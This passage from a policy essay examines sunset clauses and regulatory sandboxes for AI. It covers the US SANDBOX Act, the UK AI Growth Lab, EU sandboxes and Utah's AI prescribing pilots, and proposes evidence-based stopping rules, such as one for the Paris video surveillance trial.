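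Under this bill, a waiver that nobody renewed would end and the rule would apply again, as with a good sunset clause. But if an agency had too few staff to read the waiver applications, its rules would lapse without anyone having decided that they should. Ten years is also a long time for a temporary waiver. London's police went from their first carnival trial to planning fixed cameras in the West End in about ten years. A company that has sold a product for that long will have many customers who would object to the rule's return.

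The bill has not become law. AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, listed it as a proposal in February 2026. The latest step shown in Legisletter's *S. 2750* is the bill's referral to a Senate committee on the day Cruz introduced it. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

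Britain's AI Growth Lab is also still a proposal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) asked for evidence on a sandbox for products "that current regulation hinders". In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the responses would inform legislation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Growth Lab*, 2026). In June another minister described what the lab "would" do (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

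The law firm Wiggin explains that the British government could make some of the lab's temporary rule changes permanent through secondary legislation. Ministers write such legislation, and Parliament can usually only accept or reject it. A safeguard could therefore disappear permanently after very little debate, while the product stayed on the market.

The EU's own sandboxes exempt companies from less of the law. A company that follows the supervising authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines, but most of the law still applies to it. When the company leaves, the authority writes a report, and the company then has to meet the ordinary requirements. Each member state was supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026. An amending regulation took effect six days before that deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It gave member states another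 year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

### Human checks that loosen in stages

Utah already has a working sandbox, in which the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments there. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99, upload photographs of their face and receive a recommendation from the software. For the first 100 patients, doctors check each recommendation before it goes to a pharmacy. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that they then review decisions retrospectively up to the 500th patient and check a weekly sample after that.

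The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages somewhat differently. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription at first, and the last stage is a monthly audit of at least 10% of them. To leave the first stage, the software must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", a patient it should refuse or refer, such as a child or someone who is pregnant.

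This pilot ends a safeguard, the doctor's approval, while the AI goes on prescribing. That could be reasonable if doctors agree with almost every prescription for a skin cream, because checking them all takes time that other patients need. The office also requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and then return to having doctors review everything. The British facial recognition trials seem to have had no similar rule for automatically tightening supervision.

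100 patients are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If the software missed a hard stop in 3% of cases, it would have about a 5% chance of making no such mistake in 100 cases. It would take about 300 cases without a miss to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The office refers to "hundreds of cases", so it matters whether the first stage stops at 100.

Doctronic, the first company in Utah's prescribing programme, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for doctors to check the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by 5–10% each month. It lists several measures, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure the company must reach.

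The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents a later pilot, with Legion Health, as a way to gather evidence before making permanent policy. This pilot does have pass marks. The trade site DevStyler reports that doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and 99% of the next 1,000. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first test by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second.

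Unless the office extends a pilot, the waiver ends and the ordinary rule returns, which is the right default. The timing of the evidence is worse, because the final report can arrive after the office has decided. Doctronic had to request an extension at least 30 days before its agreement ended, and the office had to answer before the end date, but the company's final report was not due until up to 30 days afterwards. The office would therefore have to rely on its own audits and the company's monthly reports. The agreement allowed one extension of up to 12 months, but the office now says it may grant two, which would let a pilot last three years.

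In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) challenged the first pilot in a letter, complaining that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent the next day, acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

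The pilot continued, but the office has since made it stricter. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before doctors stop checking in advance, and the office removed two drugs from the list. It also discusses new proposals with a working group from the board. The office doesn't say that the letter led to these changes, though that seems likely.

Meanwhile, the programme is growing. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. The office and the licensing agency can approve each pilot by signing an agreement, without a vote.

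### AI laws with an end date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 had an expiry date, which legislators extended in 2025, according to Recording Law's *Utah AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). In March 2026 the governor signed a bill further expanding the sandbox programme, which had passed the House 69–0 and the Senate 28–0, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker. These votes suggest that an expiry date puts little pressure on a programme with no organised opponents in the legislature.

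The 2024 act created the AI office and required people in regulated occupations to disclose their use of AI. If a law like this expires, the public loses a protection but the AI systems stay in use. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions and waivers. Protections are better given review dates, so that they stay in force if lawmakers do nothing. The EU chose a review for the AI Act.

| Proposal or law | What can end | Who decides | Evidence | If nobody acts | Status in late 2026 |
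|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU limits on live facial recognition | Approval for one use | Judge or independent authority | Police request and impact assessment | Approval ends, ban stays | In force |
| US SANDBOX Act | Waiver of federal rules | White House science office | Company's application and agencies' views | Waiver ends, but unanswered applications succeed | Not enacted |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Temporary change to rules | Probably ministers | Monitoring, details unsettled | Unsettled | Proposal |
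| EU sandboxes | Supervised testing and protection from fines | National authority | Authority's exit report | Ordinary rules apply | Deadline moved to August 2027 |
| Utah prescribing pilots | Licensing rule's waiver and, earlier, doctors' advance checks | AI office and licensing agency | Company reports and audits | Waiver ends; advance checks continue | Running |
| Utah AI Policy Act | The law itself | State legislature | No set test | Law expires | Extended in 2025 |

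### Rules for an AI trial

Whoever approves a trial should write down beforehand which result would end it. South Wales Police apparently had no such threshold in 2017. Utah's 95% requirement is better, and the office says that a company that misses a benchmark is stopped from advancing rather than given more time.

The evaluator should be independent of both the operator and the supplier. The Metropolitan Police let two academics review its trials but was free to reject their findings. The evaluator should therefore report to the people who decide on renewal, and publish the report before they decide. Utah announced outside evaluators in October 2026 (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Its Nolla contract lets auditors vetted by the state's AI policy office see patient data without names (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence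 Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

Independent evaluation also costs money. *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the AI Growth Lab* (Webster, 2026) lists Britain's surveillance camera regulator as having one to nine employees. An office that small could hardly evaluate a national sandbox.

A comparison group, which the Croydon facial recognition pilot lacked, would show whether the system achieves more than the alternative. In Utah, the office could randomly assign some willing acne patients to an ordinary online appointment with a doctor, then compare their skin and side effects after three months with those of patients treated by the software. The office can't measure this by how often the software agrees with doctors, because if doctors prescribe too many antibiotic creams, software that agrees with them 99%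 of the time will too.

During the trial, the authorities should be able to narrow its scope but not widen it. France broke this rule with the RIPOST law. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hoped the service would one day treat patients from the age of 13. Nolla's contract lets the parties amend the plan in writing if all of them sign, but treating teenagers should require a new trial, in which doctors again check everything for the first patients.

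The budget has to cover removing the system. Otherwise the equipment stays in place and is easy to switch back on, as with Seattle's stadium cameras. Software costs less to remove, but only if somebody can still do the work without it. A clinic that has dismissed the staff who handled prescription renewals can't simply end its AI pilot. For AI, the removal budget should therefore pay to keep the old process available until the final decision.

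Singapore set a good example by deleting its contact-tracing data and dismantling the servers. With AI, deleting the records may not be enough, because a model trained on them keeps much of what it learned. Doctronic's proposal mentions feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Utah prohibits Nolla from selling or transferring patient data, but such a ban alone would not stop a company from keeping a model it had improved with that data. A contract could forbid training on trial data, require the company to delete the model version trained on it, or openly let the company keep the improvement as part of its compensation. Officials should still preserve anonymous results, since Singapore can no longer work out how much its app contributed.

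Finally, legislators should vote on a renewal separately rather than attach it to a bill they have to pass, as supporters of Section 702 hoped to do with the defence bill. Not every pilot needs a legislative vote. For a pilot involving acne cream, a public decision with written reasons is enough. A vote is more important when the police use the system on people who cannot refuse, or when a temporary waiver becomes permanent.

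### A stopping rule for the Paris trial

Suppose that the French law of 2023 had contained the following rule for algorithmic video surveillance:

1. Independent evaluators judge each task separately, such as detecting intrusions or abandoned objects.
2. They need at least 100 alerts per task. For rarer events, they stage incidents and count how many the software detects, against a pass mark set in advance.
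3. If at least half of the alerts are operationally relevant, the task may continue.
4. If fewer than a quarter are, it stops.
5. If the share is in between, Parliament may extend the task once, for a year, at the same kinds of event.
6. If nobody has published a result by the end date, the task stops.

According to the official committee that evaluated the trial in January 2025, the software produced 270 alerts for abandoned objects at SNCF, the national railway company. Of these, 62% were false, and roughly 80 were correct but of no use to the staff. The other 21 alerts, about 8% of the total, were operationally relevant, and the task would have stopped at that rate.

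Chance can hardly explain this result. If the alerts were independent, the true share would probably be between 5% and 12%. They were not fully independent, because one badly placed camera can raise the same false alarm all day. But even if the 270 alerts provided only as much information as 27 independent ones, the upper limit would be about 24%, still just below a quarter.

The rule would have had different results for other tasks. Intrusion detection, which the two senators had rated fairly well, might have continued, depending on the share of its alerts that were useful. Fire and fall detection would have had to pass staged tests if it produced too few alerts, and would probably have failed.

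The choice of threshold is open to dispute. If an operator needs two minutes to check an alert, the 270 alerts took nine hours, or about 26 minutes for each relevant one. A railway that sometimes clears part of a station because of a forgotten suitcase might find that acceptable. With a threshold of 5%, the same result would have been a success. Anyone choosing a threshold now already knows the result, which is why Parliament should have set one in 2023, when neither side knew whom it would favour. The evaluators should also have recorded how many of the 21 objects staff had already noticed, because an alert about a bag that a guard is standing beside is of little use.

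### Objections to these rules

Strict rules could end useful systems, but under the rule for Paris, a task whose true share of relevant alerts was 60% would almost never fall below a quarter in a sample of 100. A task with a true share of 30% would have about a one in nine chance of being stopped by bad luck, but the tool lost would be fairly weak.

Ending a medical service suddenly is harder to justify because patients may depend on it, but a short transition would address this. Doctronic's prescription renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, so patients who got one just before the service ended would have up to three months to find a doctor.

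A second objection is that short trials give weak evidence. This is a good argument against trials that end on a set date regardless of how much they have measured, as the first French trial did. Utah's stages depend on the number of patients, so a slow start doesn't shrink the sample. Its first agreement still lost some time, because Doctronic's 12 months began when the agreement was signed in October 2025, but the service didn't start until January. Nolla's 12 months began when patients could use its service. Some harms are too rare for any affordable trial to measure, so authorities need to keep checking for them after approval.

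Companies also say that they need certainty to invest. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, a collection of endorsements for the SANDBOX Act, the chip designer Arm argues that a clear waiver process "reduces uncertainty that slows innovation". That is a fair point, but it supports fixed pass marks as well as long waivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends 5 million to enter a trial, earns 1 million during it and would earn another 10 million if it passed. Entering is worthwhile if the company has more than a 40% chance of passing. A published pass mark lets it estimate that chance by testing its own product first, instead of guessing what politicians will think in two years. Clear rules would still deter some companies, mainly those that expect to fail, but also a few good ones that are unsure of their product.

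The most difficult objection to sunset clauses and pilots for AI is that the technology changes faster than anyone can review it. South Wales Police replaced its facial recognition algorithm during its trial, so a single figure for the whole trial described neither version well. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to improve its software continuously, so by the thousandth patient the software may differ a lot from the version that doctors checked at the beginning.

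An approval should therefore apply to a particular version. Before a major update, the company could run the new version on stored cases from the trial and compare its decisions with the doctors', which would take hours instead of months. Doctors would then check every prescription for a small number of new patients. A company whose software failed should be allowed to return with a better version, because a two-year-old result may be a poor guide to how the new one performs. A passing result may become outdated in the same way, so rapid change is also a reason to avoid ten-year waivers.
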